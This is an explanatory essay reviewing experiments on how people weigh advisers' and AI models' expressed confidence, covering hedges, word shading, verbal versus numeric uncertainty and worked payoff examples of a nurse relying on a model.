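On average, participants moved their estimates 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's figure and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's. The adviser's confidence had no clear effect on how far they moved. They disliked the overconfident adviser more than the unconfident one who was equally wrong, but they didn't clearly follow the overconfident adviser's advice less.

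A second study, with 377 participants and five photographs, varied whether people could see the adviser's errors. One group got free feedback on the advice, another could buy that feedback, and a third got none. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, where 100% means adopting it completely.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
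| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

With free feedback, the advisers' accuracy determined how far participants moved toward the advice, and the difference between confident and unconfident advisers could be due to chance. Without feedback, participants couldn't tell which advisers were inaccurate, so they went by confidence.

Feedback on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, half the most a participant could win on that photograph, so declining was often sensible. Participants bought feedback 22% of the time. Those with an unconfident adviser bought it 1.58 times on average, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident one. High confidence therefore persuaded people and also discouraged them from buying the feedback that could have shown it was unjustified. In the Confidence Game, by contrast, a bluff at least risked a visible failure.

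Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% of the way towards an unconfident one. Those who bought some moved about two thirds of the way towards either. But participants chose whether to buy feedback, so those who did may have been more careful from the start.

The nurse usually learns little about whether the model was right from watching the child, who may recover despite a wrong dose or get worse despite a right one. She has to look the dose up to find out.

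### Confidence in words and in manner

People can also show confidence without stating it. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose between a confident and a cautious partner for a paid task that involved guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Half read what the candidates said about their practice scores, and the confident one claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people. The other half watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. The confident one stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly.

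One group read the confident candidate's claim, and the other watched him. About 68% of each group chose him at first. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, people could choose again. Only 40% of those who had read his claim still chose him, compared with 67% of those who had watched him. In a repeat with 201 people and a different task, the figures were 36% and 66%.

Tenney and colleagues' explanation is that people can deny having claimed anything when only their manner was confident, since the man in the video never said he had done well. In a later experiment, a confident manner did backfire when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be checked. Fluent, well-organised prose might have the same effect as a confident manner. If so, a model that writes assuredly without giving a figure would keep its users' trust after an error more easily than one that had put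 its confidence at 90%.

### What people think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which participants never saw.

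With ordinary explanations, participants' estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60), while the models' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The token probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations. Participants also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's estimates were lowest when an explanation began "I am not sure", higher when it began "I am somewhat sure", and highest when it began "I am sure". People also gave higher estimates for longer explanations, although these didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the hedge. A developer could therefore raise users' confidence by making the model write more, without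 making it more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the hedge matched the model's token probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since nobody in the experiment saw only matching hedges. People who did might have relied on the hedges more.

Participants did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, even when the model's hedges matched its confidence. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. But they had to answer every question, whereas a nurse who knows the model is unsure of a dose can withhold it or look it up, so the results leave out much of the value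 of knowing when a model is unsure.

### Trusting more and deciding worse

These experiments differ in whether they measure trust, reliance or appropriate reliance. Trust is a feeling or attitude, which researchers usually measure with ratings. Reliance is what people do, such as accepting an answer or skipping a check. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

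Suppose a model gives the nurse 100 answers, and she gains 1 point for each right answer she acts on and loses 3 for each wrong one. Fifty answers come with good reasons, and 45 of those are right. The other 50 come with weak reasons, and 15 of those are right. She acts only on the first 50 and scores 45 − 15 = 30. The developer then makes every explanation longer and more polished. She rates the model as more trustworthy and now also acts on 20 of the weakly supported answers, of which 6 are right and 14 wrong. These change her score by 6 − 42 = −36, which leaves her at −6. The model is as accurate as before, but she trusts it more, relies on it more and makes worse decisions.

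In general, if a model is right a share a of the time, and she accepts a share h of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, her average result per answer is

ah − 3(1 − a)f.

A new display helps her only if a times the rise in h exceeds 3(1 − a) times the rise in f. When half the answers are wrong, h has to rise more than three times as much as f.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI-written answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The other groups saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each word according to its token probability. Participants could follow links or search the web before they decided.

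Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement with right answers (h) rose from 83% to 89%, and agreement with wrong answers (f) rose from 52% to 57%. Someone with the nurse's payoffs would have been worse off, because h and f rose by about the same amount. Participants' accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups, with no significant differences. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard, and that the AI's uncertainty scores may have been too low on its wrong answers.

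Confidence information also changed participants' behavior in ways a satisfaction survey would have missed. Their rated confidence in the AI's answers was about the same in every group, but word shading made them agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less confident in their own answers but also less likely to check them. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without confidence information.

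Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not change people's responses much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)*, about 200 participants felt slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Their confidence and how much they said they relied on the AI did not clearly differ whether they got an explanation of the uncertainty, an explanation of the verdict or neither.

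### Hedges in the right and the wrong places

An experiment with a jigsaw-like task found a much larger effect on what people accepted. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used recordings in which a person described a puzzle piece to an AI, which then chose and placed one. The person couldn't see the AI's board. The 210 participants took the person's side, judged whether the AI had placed the right piece, and said how they would respond.

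With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and were no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages about wrong placements. After these changes, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

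No real system could hedge this well, because the researchers used the answer key to place the hedges. In another condition, they placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for detecting errors. Participants deferred to these hedges too but didn't make better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. People respond to a hedge whether or not it is in the right place, so its value depends on how well the model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. However, the participants were reacting to recordings, and in a live conversation they could have asked the AI which piece it meant.

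Confidence scores that separate an AI's right answers from its wrong ones help less when the person can't do better on the cases the AI gets wrong. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which displayed confidence scores led people to accept high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

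### Numbers, words, silence or nothing

Developers disagree about whether a model should show users its confidence. When that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, omitting it avoids adding misleading information. Poelitz and colleagues also cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's observed accuracy affected whether people accepted its answers more than its stated confidence did. But people who see no confidence figure still form an opinion of the model's accuracy, and Steyvers and colleagues found that unhedged explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of its multiple-choice answers. Omitting confidence works best for the minority of users who see the outcomes of many answers.

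Yona and colleagues prefer hedging to abstention because abstention withholds right answers along with wrong ones. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge counts as a hypothesis for the user to check. They also want hedges to give the reason for the doubt. A nurse asking about a dose would know to look it up if the system answered "I do not recall", or to rephrase her question if it answered "it depends on what you meant".

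One objection to hedging is that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge only the doubtful detail, such as one date or one line of code, and state the rest plainly. This approach may carry risks, because word shading also marked individual details and led people to accept more wrong answers. But a sentence that says which fact is in doubt could work better than shading, which is based on token probabilities that partly reflect the choice of wording.

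Another worry is that hedges become uninformative when a model overuses them. Suppose a nurse gains 1 point by acting on a right answer and loses 3 by acting on a wrong one. A model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and hedges 15 of the 20 wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. If she acts only on the 75 unhedged answers, 70 of which are right, she gains 55 points. If the model hedges everything, perhaps because its developer fears blame, she can't use the hedges to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. She can then act on all 100 answers and gain 20 points, or act on none and gain nothing. She may also learn to ignore hedges, and keep ignoring them when she uses a model that places them well.

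Yona and colleagues agree that uniform hedging doesn't help readers tell which answers are reliable. Their proposal depends on models hedging selectively, which many models do badly. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, tested five commercial models and found that the link between how confident the models sounded and how accurate they were ranged from perfect to reversed, with more confident phrasing accompanying less accurate answers.

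Even a well-placed hedge is vague. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. They also take it to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more serious, such as deafness rather than insomnia. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human? (2025)* argues that hedging in words is a natural way to express confidence and takes few resources, but acknowledges that readers interpret the same hedge very differently.

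The wording of a hedge also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Poelitz and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that people accepted fewer answers but accuracy did not improve. In both accounts, people relied less on the model, which could help or harm them depending on which answers they rejected.

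Numbers avoid some of this vagueness, and Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners tend to prefer them, though speakers tend to prefer words. But a number can make the model seem more precise than it is, and people who are uncomfortable with numbers may misread it. "I think" may be enough for someone asking about a film. A number is more useful to the nurse, because she can compare it with her reliance threshold. Her hospital can also check how many of a year's "90%" answers gave the right dose, whereas "probably" is so vague that almost no record would prove it wrong.
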